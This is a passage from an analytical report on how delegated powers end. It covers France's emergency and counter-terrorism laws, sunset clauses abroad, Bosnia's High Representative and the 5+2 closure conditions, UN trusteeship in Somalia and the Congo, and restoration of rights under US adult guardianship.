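The fixed term did affect house arrest. Each order expired with the extension law under which the minister had made it, so officials had to review every file again. On 25 February 2016, 271 people were under house arrest on suspicion of violent radicalisation, and the ministry renewed only 70 of those orders. After that the number hardly fell. In mid-November 2016, 95 orders were in force, and in the summer of 2017 the law committee of the Assemblée nationale heard that 62 still were.

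Of the 95 people, 47 had first received an order before the end of February 2016. Raimbourg and Poisson wondered why prosecutors had not charged them, since several of the orders described conduct that looked like a crime. Each of these people faced the same problem as the country. If a man reports to the police three times a day and does nothing suspicious, he may be harmless, or the order may be working. The monitors proposed a limit of eight months of house arrest in any twelve, which the minister could exceed only if new facts had come to light. Under that rule, the suspect would no longer have to prove that he was safe.

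Meanwhile, the authorities were using the powers for other purposes. Before the Paris climate conference of December 2015, the ministry issued house-arrest orders against 27 people it regarded as radical protesters, though it managed to serve only twelve. Prefects used emergency powers during protests against a labour law and in clearing the migrant camp at Calais. The Council of State held that the 1955 law allowed this, because a house-arrest order need not concern the kind of danger that had led to the emergency. Machiavelli's dictator did not have this freedom. Each additional use gives officials a reason to keep the powers even after the original danger has ended, and Raimbourg and Poisson observed that the services had by then "tamed" the emergency, which made it harder to end.

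### From emergency law to ordinary law

The emergency ended on 1 November 2017, two days after a counter-terrorism law known as SILT was promulgated. The law let prefects set up security perimeters, close places of worship and have homes searched, and it let the interior minister restrict suspects' movements. These powers were narrower than the emergency ones because a judge had to approve each search beforehand and the minister could not confine a suspect to an area smaller than a municipality.

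The four SILT measures had their own sunset clause, set for the end of 2020. In the 2019–20 session a speaker told the law committee of the Assemblée nationale that the measures still seemed indispensable. There had been 167 home searches, 18 of which led to a judicial investigation, and the measures had helped foil at least one attack. The speaker found it harder to assess a trial of algorithmic surveillance, partly because some of the results were secret. Parliament then moved the end date to 31 July 2021 because the pandemic had disrupted its timetable, and on 30 July 2021 a new law made the measures permanent.

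France ended its state of emergency but never restored the law as it stood before November 2015. Parliament did withdraw the power to search without a judge's approval, and searches under SILT took place at a small fraction of the emergency's pace, when police carried out 4,292 in about a year. The emergency became easier to end once ordinary law included enough of its powers that ministers gave up little by ending it.

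Raimbourg and Poisson had suggested capping each extension at six months. Of the six extensions, this would have shortened only the fifth, and they admitted that any later law could override the cap. More ambitiously, they proposed putting the emergency's rules into a kind of law that parliament cannot amend in a hurry. This addressed a real problem, because parliament had passed the law of July 2016 within three days of receiving the bill and had used it to change criminal procedure as well. They also proposed considering a special majority for extensions, but this might not have mattered much right after an attack, when nearly everyone votes for an extension.

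### How often sunset clauses lead to an ending

France is not unusual, since Molloy and colleagues conclude that legislatures renew emergency laws with sunset clauses, or make them permanent, more often than they let them expire. The US Congress set 16 sections of the Patriot Act to lapse at the end of 2005, then reauthorised the Act several times after very little evaluation. Molloy and colleagues also cite an international study by John Finn, who found that anti-terrorism laws hardly ever expire. Blackbourn (2016), in *Do sunset clauses work?*, reached much the same conclusion about Australian and British laws.

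Nobody in this literature offers a reliable rate. *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws* (McGarrity, Gulati and Williams, 2013) found only two Australian federal anti-terrorism laws with a sunset clause. The sample is also lopsided, because most of the research concerns terrorism, where the end of the danger is unusually hard to see. The research supports a pessimistic view of counter-terrorism sunsets but is much weaker evidence about sunsets for floods or epidemics.

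Few legislators often take part in renewal debates. According to the University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses*, only four members of the House of Lords spoke in 2003 on renewing the indefinite detention of foreign terrorist suspects, including the minister asking for it. In 2006, 13 MPs attended the first debate on renewing control orders, which restricted suspects' movements and contacts. But according to PSA Parliaments' *Sunset clauses in anti-terrorism laws* (2016), such debates twice led the Lords to defy their own convention against voting down secondary legislation.

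In Australia, a detention power outlasted strong evidence that it was unnecessary. In 2003 parliament let ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency, question people under compulsion and hold them for up to seven days. The opposition agreed because the powers would expire after three years. In 2006 parliament renewed them for ten years, although its own committee had recommended five. Blackbourn and McGarrity (2016), in *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security*, report that ASIO never sought to detain anyone. In 2012 the independent monitor, Bret Walker, could find no real or hypothetical scenario in which it would need to. Parliament still extended the power in 2014 and ordered another review. The evidence did eventually have an effect, and parliament abolished the detention power in 2020, eight years after Walker's finding.

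ASIO's compulsory questioning power is still in force. The Parliament of Australia's *Review of the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation Amendment Bill (No. 1) 2025* (2025) reports that the responsible committee took no evidence in 2025 on extending the power by 18 months because the expiry date was so close. The committee wanted the extra time for a proper review, and Parliament passed the extension three days before the deadline. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *ASIO's “Police State” Compulsory Questioning Regime Has Been Expanded* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Parliament declined to make the power permanent, but widened it and renewed it for three years.

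### Emergencies that ended on time

France has ended other emergencies without much trouble. It declared one in November 2005, during riots in the suburbs, and parliament extended it for three months. The government lifted it early, on 4 January 2006, after a single emergency search and no house arrests. It declared another in May 2024, during riots in New Caledonia, and let it lapse without asking for an extension. The government had made 29 house-arrest orders in six days and none after 21 May, which a speaker in the law committee of the Assemblée nationale took as a sign that emergency powers lose their value with time. Anyone can see whether riots have stopped, and a government that lifts an emergency too soon finds out quickly.

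Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 is a larger example. Parliament passed it in about four days, and among other things it let police and health officials detain people suspected of being infectious. The Act had a two-year sunset clause, and most of its temporary powers expired on schedule at the end of 24 March 2022. Ministers extended a few, mainly for courts, by six months.

Low infection numbers during England's lockdowns posed the same problem, since they might only have meant that the restrictions were working. But England lifted its restrictions in stages in 2021, with at least five weeks between the main steps, and ministers looked at hospital admissions before taking the next one. They could therefore see what happened with fewer restrictions, which France could not learn by counting plots while its powers were still in force. Lockdowns also restricted nearly every voter, whereas France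 had put 434 people under house arrest by December 2016, few of whom had any political influence.

The British success was limited, though. Ministers had imposed England's lockdowns mainly under a 1984 public health law, which stayed in force, so they could let the 2020 Act expire and keep the power to order another.

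## Bosnia's High Representative and the conditions for closing the office

Since 1997, the High Representative in Bosnia and Herzegovina, a foreign diplomat, has had the power to impose laws and dismiss elected officials. A council of foreign governments decides when his office may close, and unlike the deputies who kept extending France's state of emergency, its members don't answer to the voters affected. The council first set a closing date, then postponed it, and in 2008 replaced it with seven requirements. At the end of 2026 Bosnia had clearly met only one of them.

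The Dayton agreement of 1995 ended three and a half years of war in Bosnia. Annex 10 of the agreement created a High Representative to oversee the civilian side of the settlement. Dayton kept Bosnia as one state with a weak central government, but divided most of it between two largely self-governing *entities*: Republika Srpska, where most people are Serbs, and the Federation, where most are Bosniaks or Croats.

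Bosnia's elected institutions are the delegator here and the High Representative is the delegate. The judge of the exit condition is the Steering Board of the Peace Implementation Council (PIC), a group of governments and international bodies that appoints the High Representative and gives him political guidance. These terms fit imperfectly, because Bosnia's wartime leaders accepted a mediator under heavy foreign pressure, and the office became much more powerful two years later.

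### From mediator to lawmaker

This early history comes mainly from *Travails of the European Raj* (2003) by Knaus and Martin, two critics of the office who ran a think tank that worked on the Balkans. At first the High Representative could only advise and persuade. Wartime leaders stopped refugees from returning and hindered the new joint institutions, and he could do little about it. In May 1997 the Peace Implementation Council (PIC) let him act against broadcasts that incited violence. Peacekeeping troops seized the transmitters of Bosnian Serb television, and he demanded that its managers resign. The operation succeeded so well that in December the PIC, meeting in Bonn, let him impose laws and remove officials who obstructed the peace. It set no clear limits on these *Bonn powers*, and dismissed officials had no independent body to appeal to.

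Knaus and Martin count 31 uses of the powers in 1998, 54 in 2001 and 153 in 2002, or roughly 2.6, 4.5 and 13 a month. They also give monthly averages for each High Representative: four under Carlos Westendorp (1997–99), three times as many under Wolfgang Petritsch (1999–2002), and about 14 under Paddy Ashdown, who took over in May 2002. The average for Petritsch does not fit the annual counts. He served for about 33 months, including all of 2001, so twelve decisions a month would make nearly 400. Only 54 fell in 2001, so he would have had to make more than 16 a month during the rest of his term, a higher rate than Ashdown's. Perhaps the averages count each dismissed official separately. The annual counts are safer to use, and they show about five times as many decisions in 2002 as in 1998.

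High Representatives also began using the powers for different purposes. In the summer of 1999 Petritsch dismissed Mile Marčeta, the elected Serb mayor of Drvar. Marčeta had campaigned for refugees to return, and Croat extremists had savagely beaten him when he went back himself. In the written decision, Petritsch praised Marčeta's work for refugees and wrote that he was removing him because the attack and continuing threats kept him from his daily duties.

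In 2000 the office set up a complaints procedure to find corrupt judges. In the Federation, 572 complaints in 2002 led to 70 investigations, and in the whole country only six judges and prosecutors lost their posts. The office then required every judge and prosecutor to resign and reapply, so each had to prove their own fitness. The Council of Europe objected that the office was removing judges with life tenure without showing that any of them had done wrong.

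Knaus and Martin describe this as a case of moving goalposts, or, in this report's terms, a rising threshold. The office first said that Bosnia needed law and order and basic institutions. When Bosnia had those, the office cited nationalist parties as the problem, and when these lost power, it cited crime and corruption.

### Seven requirements for closure

In October 2001 Zlatko Lagumdžija, who chaired Bosnia's Council of Ministers, asked Western ambassadors for clear measures of when Bosnia would count as a normal country that no longer needed such close supervision. Knaus and Martin report that nobody acted on the request. Drawing on Machiavelli's account of the Roman dictator, they proposed a similar rule, under which the High Representative's powers would end at a limit that anyone could verify and that someone else would enforce.

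In June 2006, the Peace Implementation Council (PIC) planned to close the Office of the High Representative (OHR) on 30 June 2007. It later postponed the closure by a year, and in February 2008 it replaced the date with five objectives and two conditions, known as *5+2*. The table gives the position in 2026. Most of it comes from OHR's *69th Report of the High Representative* (2026), which covers the period to mid-April.

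| Requirement | Position in 2026 | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Divide state property between the central state and other levels of government | Unmet. Parties from Republika Srpska and the main Croat party rejected a bill introduced in November 2025 | State parliament |
| Settle the ownership of defence property | Unmet, and part of the same dispute | State parliament |
| Complete the arbitration award for Brčko, a self-governing district that both entities had claimed | Generally positive, but Republika Srpska wants to open a branch of a government service there | Brčko's international supervisor and the arbitrators |
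| Make the state's finances sustainable | Fragile. The state began 2026 without a budget | State and entity governments |
| Entrench the rule of law | Unmet. Two laws on the judiciary are stuck, and Republika Srpska disregards Constitutional Court rulings | State parliament and the entities |
| Sign a Stabilisation and Association Agreement with the EU | Met in June 2008 | Bosnia and the EU |
| Obtain a favourable assessment from the Steering Board, based on full compliance with Dayton | Outstanding | Steering Board |

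In its next report, in October, the office found no progress on any outstanding requirement, according to Glas Slavonije's *Vijeće sigurnosti UN-a produžilo mandat EUFOR-u, većina poduprla OHR* (2026).

The Steering Board judges whether Bosnia has done enough on the five objectives, and it relies on the High Representative for much of its information. When Knaus and Martin wrote, he also chaired the PIC, and his office normally drafted the PIC's report. The 5+2 agenda is more specific than anything Lagumdžija had been offered, but it lacks the independent judge that Knaus and Martin wanted.

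The favourable assessment is the weakest part of the list. Bosnia could pass every law the PIC asked for and remain under supervision because the Board was still dissatisfied. Including the assessment is reasonable, since politicians can pass laws and then ignore them, which would still satisfy a purely formal test. But it makes closing the office depend on the consent of the governments that run it.

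The rule-of-law objective shows how the demands can grow. In 2008 the Steering Board named three ways for Bosnia to show progress: a strategy for prosecuting war crimes, a law on aliens and asylum, and a strategy for reforming the justice system. Bosnia had adopted all three by the end of that year. In 2026 the office was discussing corruption, money laundering, unfilled seats on the Constitutional Court and two new laws on the judiciary under the same objective. These are serious problems, and a strategy document does not by itself entrench the rule of law. Still, a Bosnian politician could fairly conclude that doing what the PIC asked does not make the office more likely to close.

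### The argument that the powers breed dependency

Petritsch used the Bonn powers freely but warned that they were creating a "culture of dependency". In March 2000 he said he wanted Bosnians to see that the country and its problems were theirs, and added, "We cannot do it for them". David Chandler, a British political scientist, had already made this case at length in *Bosnia: Faking Democracy after Dayton* (1999). Outside governments had first planned a transition of about a year, then extended it by two years, and then indefinitely. Chandler argued that foreign officials decided policy, which left elected politicians with little to negotiate over, and then treated the politicians' failure to negotiate as evidence that Bosnia needed foreign officials.

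Critics who say that Bosnian politicians depend on the High Representative can mean two things. The politicians may never learn to make hard compromises, or they may know how but have no need to, because the High Representative will take the unpopular decisions for them.

An example with invented numbers shows how the High Representative's powers could remove the need for party leaders to compromise. Suppose a reform is worth 5 to a party leader, but the compromise required to pass it would lose the leader votes worth 3. Without a High Representative, compromise leaves the leader with 2 and refusal leaves nothing, so the leader compromises. Now suppose the High Representative imposes the reform with probability r when the parties fail to agree. Refusal is then worth 5r on average and loses no votes, so it beats compromise whenever r is above 0.4. The High Representative could therefore discourage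 compromise in every such dispute while imposing the reform in fewer than half of them.

A general election in November 2000 brought to power the Alliance for Change, a coalition of parties that did not campaign on nationalism and that Western governments had openly favoured. The High Representative's office had originally imposed laws because nationalist parties would not pass them, so it could now have stepped back. Instead, it imposed ten laws the day after the election, on subjects from the courts to weights and measures. It also gave the incoming officials lists of bills to pass within a hundred days.

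Knaus and Martin report that several of the Alliance's main parties would form a government only if the office took charge of some of the most controversial social and economic questions. One party stated in writing that it would join only if the office agreed to penalise anybody who obstructed change. The deputy head of the office's political department complained in an email that local parties were trying to "instrumentalise us against their opponents".

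In December 2002, Ashdown told the new parliament, "The less you reform, the more I will have to." He wanted its members to act on ten pledges and 69 specific commitments that his own office had written. He presumably meant to push them to reform, but politicians who wanted a reform and feared voters' reaction to it could take his words as an offer to impose it for them.

### The argument that local leaders obstruct reform

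High Representatives have usually given a different explanation. Christian Schmidt, a former German minister who held the office from 2021 to 2026, wrote that the Dayton system "could function well enough if there were the will to make it work". In his account, some leading politicians want a weak central state because it leaves them in control of their own institutions, jobs and money, and they would obstruct the state with or without a High Representative.

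The upper house of the state parliament can meet only if a majority of the delegates from each of the three main peoples attends, so the delegates of any one people can stop all legislation by staying away. In the spring of 2026, every law that the lower house had recently passed was pending there, including laws that Bosnia needs before it can begin membership talks with the EU. Republika Srpska had also blocked the regular adjustment of how the entities share indirect taxes for nearly three years, which cost the Federation about 120 million convertible marks (some €60 million).

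State property is the hardest condition to meet. The Constitutional Court requires a state-level law to divide it, but Republika Srpska's authorities reject the Court's rulings. Schmidt thought a comprehensive solution highly unlikely in the short to medium term, and insisted the difficulty was political rather than technical.

On this view, closing the office early could endanger the state. In 2025 the assembly of Republika Srpska passed laws that challenged the constitutional order, but annulled them that October. Its government later signed a lobbying contract that indicated independence as the ultimate goal. In April 2026 Milorad Dodik, the leader of its ruling party, again spoke of a permanent union with Serbia.

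In the calculation above, a leader like this regards the reform as a loss, so refusing is the better choice at any value of r. If dependency is the main problem, politicians should start to compromise once they believe the High Representative will not intervene, but restraint will change little if the main problem is obstruction.

### Comparing the two explanations with events

High Representatives have tried restraint several times. Christian Schwarz-Schilling, who succeeded Ashdown in 2006, used the powers much less and promised to leave decisions to Bosnians. In April of that year, a package of constitutional amendments that the main parties had negotiated fell two votes short in the lower house. Valentin Inzko rarely used the powers for most of his term, from 2009 to 2021, and the state property dispute was still unresolved when he left. Over the winter of 2025–26 foreign governments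 again emphasised "domestic ownership", and Schmidt reported no major breakthrough.

This counts against a simple version of the dependency argument, but less than it first appears. The powers remained in force throughout, so politicians could wait for a more active High Representative. They got one in Schmidt, whose interventions included changing the election rules in 2022 and 2023. A few months of restraint before a general election are also too short to test whether parties can learn to compromise.

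The state budget gives better evidence. In 25 years Bosnia's politicians have adopted it on time only five times, most recently for 2017. In June 2022 Schmidt decreed that temporary financing would continue whenever there was no budget. He had a good reason, since some of the parties that block the budget want the state institutions to fail. The decree cannot have caused the delays, which were already routine, but it lets parties block the budget without risking a complete shutdown of the institutions.

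The dispute over state property shows both forces, each in a different part of the country. Republika Srpska rejects a state property law, and nothing suggests that it is waiting for a High Representative to impose one. In the Federation, where the authorities make a serious effort to obey a ban on disposing of state property, mayors complain that they cannot issue building permits or attract investment. In early 2026 there were renewed calls for the High Representative to use his powers to resolve the problem. Federation politicians who might otherwise have to offer Republika Srpska something in return for its agreement can appeal to him instead.

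The question of state property remains unsettled largely because too few Bosnian politicians will vote for the same settlement, not because the country lacks people who can draft one. Fejzović (2026) reports in *Novi dokument nudi rješenje za državnu imovinu i put ka zatvaranju OHR-a* that GEOPOL, a Sarajevo research centre, published a 24-page proposal on state property by seven Bosnian experts in June 2026. The experts wanted domestic institutions to take a more active role instead of relying on foreign intervention.

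Brčko also suggests that foreign rule need not destroy local capacity. An international supervisor with sweeping powers ran much of the district's public life from 1997 and suspended routine supervision in 2012. In March 2026, leaders from several rival parties there declared that the district's institutions could settle everything within their competence by themselves. This was somewhat optimistic, since the supervisor had brought them together a few months earlier to agree on two administrative laws, but they did agree on most of the disputed points. Brčko is small and has unusual institutions, so it is only modest evidence about the rest of the country.

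Obstruction probably explains why Bosnia has not met the property and rule-of-law objectives. Dependency on the High Representative probably helps explain why the politicians responsible face so few consequences, and why their opponents often turn to the High Representative for help. Politicians also disagree about whether the office should close. The leaders of Republika Srpska want it closed but refuse the property law that would remove one of the main reasons for keeping it. Many Bosniak politicians would accept such a law but prefer to keep the office.

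The property objective is nearly impossible to meet under the current rules, but the delegation is probably not the reason. The vetoes come from the Dayton constitution, and Republika Srpska would have had reasons to use them even if there had never been a High Representative. The requirement for a favourable assessment does come from the delegation, because without the office Bosnia would not need the Steering Board's approval to govern itself.

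### Half a year without an agreed successor

Schmidt announced his resignation in May 2026, a few days before he briefed the Security Council (United Nations, *10150th Meeting (AM)*). Glas Slavonije reports that he left under pressure from the Trump administration. The Steering Board met for two days in early June and failed to choose a successor (Xinhua, *International body fails to agree on new BiH High Representative*, 2026). According to Mavrak's *Upravni odbor PIC-a i dalje bez odluke o novom visokom predstavniku* (2026), the US insisted on the Italian diplomat Antonio Zanardi Landi, while European governments wanted the French diplomat René Troccaz, who they thought would better represent EU interests.

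On 30 June the Board's ambassadors named Schmidt's deputy, the American diplomat Louis Crishock, as acting High Representative. Federalna's *PIC imenovao Louisa J. Crishocka za vršioca dužnosti visokog predstavnika za BiH* (2026) records that they aimed to make a permanent appointment by 14 July. They met again that day without reaching a decision, and agreed that Crishock would stay on until they did. He was still acting High Representative in December.

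The same Board would have to agree on the favourable assessment needed for closure. If its members cannot agree on the next High Representative, they may find it just as hard to agree on whether Bosnia complies with Dayton. Their disagreement also weakens the office in the meantime. Šajinović (2026) argues in *OHR ostao bez prvog čovjeka, ali pravi problem je mnogo veći* that without joint support the next High Representative will have no real power either. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, he would keep formal authority but lose real authority. Bosnian politicians could then regain control without meeting any of the outstanding requirements.

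The Security Council debated Bosnia on 30 October. Tammy Bruce, the US ambassador, supported Crishock's efforts to have local leaders gradually take on more responsibility. France wanted a permanent High Representative appointed as soon as possible, and Britain clearly supported the office. Russia and China wanted foreign governments to hand over all responsibility at once. Denis Bećirović, the Bosniak politician who then chaired Bosnia's three-member presidency, asked the Council to keep the office because Republika Srpska was preparing for secession.

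So one of Bosnia's leaders was asking the High Representative to stay. This does not make that leader unduly dependent on the office, since he may be right about the danger. But Bosnia has no single position on what should happen to the office, because its leaders disagree about that too.

The Western members of the Council have traditionally opposed any timetable for closure that does not refer to 5+2, according to Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). On 2 December, after a two-day meeting of the Steering Board's political directors, Crishock said that the politicians elected in October had an opportunity to make progress on 5+2. He called passing a state property law an urgent duty of the state institutions, according to Dnevnik.ba's *Crishock* (2026). Schmidt had said much the same in the spring.

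### A last High Representative with one task

The most developed alternative came in October 2026 from Christopher Geidt, a member of the British House of Lords who had advised several High Representatives. Federalna's *Britanski parlamentarac* (2026) sets out his plan to use the office once more to make it unnecessary, rather than abolish it now or keep it indefinitely. Foreign ministers would reconvene the PIC and reduce the mandate to the single task of negotiating how Bosnia will be governed after the office closes. They would appoint someone with enough authority to satisfy both Washington and the Europeans, and direct the Bonn powers towards that end. Klix.ba's *Britanski lord predlaže kako zatvoriti OHR* (2026) adds that the final High Representative would work to a clear deadline. Carl Bildt, the first High Representative, joined Geidt in calling for a redefined mandate.

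Geidt accepts much of the dependency argument. He thinks Bosnian politicians behave provocatively because the High Representative's powers protect them from the consequences. He also thinks the US is right to want an end to unlimited foreign supervision, but that weakening the office will not by itself make Americans want to invest in Bosnia.

Giving the High Representative the single task of negotiating his own replacement has an advantage over the 5+2 agenda. He would have fewer reasons to stay than under 5+2, where he can always find more to improve in public finances, the courts and the treatment of property. Politicians who count on a later intervention would also know that this intervention was the last.

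The plan has to provide for the possibility that the talks fail by the deadline. If the office closes regardless, Republika Srpska can refuse every proposal and wait. If the PIC can extend the deadline, the parties may doubt it, because the PIC extended an earlier deadline in 2007 and abandoned the idea of having one in 2008. The last High Representative under Geidt's proposal could break a deadlock by imposing a settlement, but that might be the least durable result, since Republika Srpska already disregards rulings from Bosnia's highest court. An imposed property law might satisfy the wording of 5+2 without any of the parties being committed to it.

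Geidt could answer that the existing arrangement has no better plan for failure, since it simply continues. A credible closing date would at least make politicians in the Federation consider what they needed to secure from their opponents before then. It is much less certain that the date would move Republika Srpska, and the plan probably needs a penalty for refusing that does not depend on the Bonn powers, such as delayed EU funds.

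### Independence on a fixed date

In 1949 the UN General Assembly decided that Italian Somaliland, a former colony that Britain had occupied during the war, would become independent after ten years. Italy returned to run it in April 1950 under a trusteeship that was to end in December 1960, a date Italy could not postpone. Other UN trust territories had no such date. Their administrators were supposed to guide them towards self-government or independence as circumstances allowed, so they could delay by deciding that circumstances did not yet allow it.

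Italy could not extend its stay if too few Somalis were trained, so it had to put them into office while it was still there. A UN advisory council in the capital, Mogadishu, watched its work. Somalis elected town councils in 1954 and a national assembly in 1956, when a Somali government took over much of the daily administration. In the earlier model of skill decay, this means the practice share rose before the handback instead of after it. Somalia became independent on 1 July 1960, five months early, and joined with the former British protectorate to the north the same day.

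The new state was poor and relied on foreign aid, but it held competitive elections for nine years. In 1967 its first president lost a vote in parliament and left office peacefully. The army seized power in 1969. This is a decent result for a country with so few trained officials in 1950, but it can't show that ten years was the right length for the trusteeship. A longer one might have ended the same way.

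On 14 December 1960 the General Assembly passed Resolution 1514, which rejected unpreparedness as a pretext for delaying any colony's independence. The vote was 89 to none, with nine countries abstaining, including the US, Britain, France and Belgium. The resolution called on colonial powers to transfer all authority to the people of their territories "without any conditions or reservations". It does not govern Bosnia, which has been a sovereign member of the UN since 1992 and whose leaders signed Dayton. But its reasoning is hard to confine to colonies, because any foreign supervisor who judges readiness faces the same temptation to use unpreparedness as a pretext for staying.

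The members who voted for it knew the harm an unprepared exit could do because they were watching one in the Belgian Congo, which had become independent on 30 June 1960, the day before Somalia. A few years earlier, the Belgian academic Jef Van Bilsen had caused outrage at home by proposing to prepare the colony for independence over thirty years. In January 1960, after riots and with nationalist parties gaining ground, Belgium agreed to leave in five months. By the usual estimates, fewer than thirty Congolese had university degrees. The army of about 25,000 men had no Congolese officers.

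The soldiers mutinied within a week. Thousands of Belgian officials fled, and Belgium sent in troops without the new government's consent. On 11 July the mining province of Katanga declared its secession, with Belgian support. The following January, Katanga's leaders and Belgian officers had Patrice Lumumba, the deposed prime minister, shot. UN troops stayed until 1964, and estimates of the death toll run to around 100,000.

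Unreadiness was an important cause of this, but a longer stay on the same terms would not have cured it. The army lacked Congolese officers because Belgium had not commissioned any, and Belgium could have gone another thirty years without doing so. Belgium held control by conquest, not by delegation from the Congolese people, but the mechanism is the one Kant described. Katanga's copper and Belgium's support for its secession were also causes, and neither resulted from the shortage of officers.

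Katanga is the more relevant warning for Bosnia, where a region with outside backing could try to secede if the High Representative left. The country would not lose its administration overnight, because it has had its own ministers, judges and civil servants for three decades and a joint army since 2006. The EU's peacekeeping force, EUFOR, is separate from the office and could stay after it closed. But on 30 October the Security Council renewed the force's mandate for only a year, and Russia could veto the next renewal. Governments that want to set a closing date for the office would do well to settle first how the troops could stay beyond it.

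## Proving capacity while under adult guardianship

Courts judge whether individual adults can manage without supervision, much as a board of foreign governments does for Bosnia. When a judge finds that a person cannot make decisions about money, health or where to live, the court can transfer those decisions to a guardian, who may be a relative, a professional or a public agency. Some US states call this a conservatorship. A limited order covers only the decisions it lists, and a full order gives the guardian nearly all of them. Courts mostly choose full orders. *Democracy Denied for Disabled Americans*, from the advocacy organisation Center for American Progress, reports that 96% of the guardianships granted in Virginia between 2015 and 2021 were full.

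The adult is the delegator only in a loose sense, because a court hands over control on her behalf, often against her wishes. The guardian is the delegate, and the court decides whether the exit condition has been met. Unlike Bosnia's Steering Board, the court has no office of its own to preserve, so the difficulty lies mostly in the evidence she must present.

*Guardianship Termination and Restoration of Rights* (Wood and Pogach, 2018) says that a US court can restore a person's rights if they have regained the ability to make decisions, if they have enough help from other people to manage without a guardian, or if new evidence shows that they never met the legal test for having one. In each case the person needs evidence, and living under a guardian makes it harder to get.

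### A petition step by step

Nicholas Clouse was 18 when a car crash in Indiana left him with a brain injury so severe that he didn't recognise his family. His mother and stepfather became his guardians and said the arrangement would be temporary. He recovered, found work as a welder and married, with his parents' permission, according to KFF Health News' *A Catch-22 Trips Up Some in Legal Guardianship*. Years later he still needed their permission to put petrol in his car. This is Clouse's account, and his parents' lawyer did not respond to the reporters.

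Someone in Clouse's position first has to know that a guardianship can end. When JLARC, the Virginia legislature's audit commission, reviewed the state's system in 2021, the order appointing a guardian did not have to mention this. The revised Uniform Act, a model law that states can adopt, requires the court to tell people about restoration within 14 days of appointing the guardian.

She then has to get her request before a judge. The National Council on Disability's *Beyond Guardianship* (2018) reports that 20 states accept a handwritten note or a spoken request, but that experts consulted for the main study of restoration worried that courts sometimes ignore such requests. In New Jersey, the guardian and family members must be notified of the application, according to JD Supra's *Can a Guardianship Be Reversed?*, so a guardian who wants to oppose it will know about it.

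Hiring a lawyer is even harder. A court has already found that the client cannot manage her own legal affairs, so a lawyer may doubt that she can sign a contract or give instructions. The guardian also controls the money she would use to pay the lawyer. Clouse's parents were his guardians, so he needed their approval to hire a lawyer to oppose them. He eventually found free help from Indiana Disability Rights, and they filed a petition in January 2021.

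Wood and Pogach report that courts usually rely on a clinician's assessment and on what they see of the person at the hearing, and that some also listen to friends, relatives and service providers. An independent assessment costs money, which the guardian controls. Everyday evidence of capacity may not exist, because someone whose guardian pays the rent has no record of paying it on time. Ruth, in the household example, also had no such record, but she didn't have to persuade a judge. One woman told the National Council on Disability that she had to prove for six months straight that she could budget, and that it took three years to get her rights back.

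A calm life under guardianship also does little to prove a person's capacity. If their bills are paid and their health is steady, the guardian can say the arrangement is working. If things go badly, that looks like a reason for more protection. French deputies faced the same difficulty when they tried to learn from a quiet half-year under emergency powers. The obvious way to test a person's capacity is to let them make some decisions and see what happens, but a full guardianship order prevents this.

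Clouse was better placed than most to prove his capacity because he had a job and a family. His parents insisted on a psychological evaluation, which found that he did not need a guardian and that having one was reducing his ability to make independent decisions.

A guardian who opposes a petition to end the guardianship can often charge the cost to the person's own estate. After a Colorado appeals court allowed this, the legislature barred guardians from opposing or interfering with a petition that the person brings. Guardians elsewhere could still charge the estate at the time of the National Council on Disability's report. In one case, the lawyer the court had first appointed for the person testified that the guardianship should continue, and the estate paid him too. The person still won after several hearings.

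Clouse's parents gave in that August, about eight months after he filed. If he had lost, he might have had to wait before trying again. In 17 states, courts must or may forbid petitions for up to a year, and a few other states impose a six-month wait after a failed attempt.

For years he had been well enough to leave guardianship, but he remained in it mainly because he could not hire a lawyer without his guardians' consent. Once he had a lawyer, the guardianship ended within months.

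### Who has to prove what

The outcome can also depend on who has to persuade the judge and how strong their evidence must be. The strictest states require the petitioner to give "clear and convincing" evidence of her capacity. Others require her to show only that she more likely than not has capacity. Under the Uniform Act, she needs only a *prima facie* case, meaning enough evidence to support her claim if nobody rebuts it. Whoever opposes her must then give clear and convincing evidence that she still needs a guardian.

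The table shows what this means if "clear and convincing" stands for a probability of more than 75%. Courts don't attach a number to the phrase, so the figure is only an illustration.

| Rule | States | The petitioner wins if the judge puts the chance that she has capacity at |
|---|---|---|
| She must give clear and convincing evidence | 8 | more than 75% |
| She must show that capacity is more likely than not | 7 | more than 50% |
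| She makes a *prima facie* case, then her opponent must give clear and convincing evidence | 2 | 25% or more |
| The statute sets no standard | 34, including Washington, DC | whatever the court requires |

When a petitioner has no recent record of making decisions, the judge will often be unsure whether she has capacity. Suppose the judge puts the chance at 40%. She wins under the Uniform Act's rule and loses under the two above it. Shifting the burden therefore helps most where guardianship has kept people from gathering evidence. The drawback is that the judge in this example restores her rights despite thinking she probably lacks capacity.

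Even a low initial burden of proof can stop people from regaining their rights. In North Dakota, the guardian must prove incapacity only after the person under guardianship makes a *prima facie* case for restoring their rights. In 2017, the state's Supreme Court upheld a decision not to restore the rights of a woman known as M.E., according to Justia's *Guardianship & Conservatorship of M.E.* (2017). She had argued that no evidence showed she was unable to care for herself, but the court held that she had not made a *prima facie* case, so the guardian never had to prove incapacity.

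### What the court records show

The main study of restoration is a 2017 report by Erica Wood, Pamela Teaster and Jenica Cassidy for the American Bar Association and Virginia Tech, which the National Council on Disability summarises. Only four states could give them court data, and they found 275 restorations there over three years. Four-fifths of the people were between 17 and 59, and 70% had estates worth less than $50,000. Mental illness was the reason for about a third of the guardianships and intellectual disability for about a fifth. Few of the people had dementia.

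The files covered only successful petitions, so they cannot show why others fail. These cases look surprisingly easy. Guardians filed 40% of the petitions, and people under guardianship filed almost as many. Hardly anyone objected, and 42% of those under guardianship had no lawyer. North Carolina also supplied the outcomes of 223 cases from 2010 to 2015, and about three-quarters succeeded. This good success rate among decided cases suggests that many of the obstacles come earlier, at least in that state.

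Wood, Teaster and Cassidy also reviewed published court decisions going back to 1845, concentrating on 57 cases since 1984. Petitions succeeded 33% of the time when the guardian opposed them and 50% when the guardian supported them. This is weak evidence that opposition lowers the chance of success, because the numbers are small, published decisions over-represent disputes that reached an appeal court, and guardians presumably oppose less convincing petitions more often.

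Restoration of rights is rare in Virginia, the one state with a reasonably complete count. The state's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC) found that about 30 adults regained their rights between October 2018 and March 2021. That was 0.25% of everyone under guardianship, or roughly one person in a thousand each year. The Center for American Progress reports only ten restorations from 2015 to 2021, perhaps because it counted only guardianships that began in those years.

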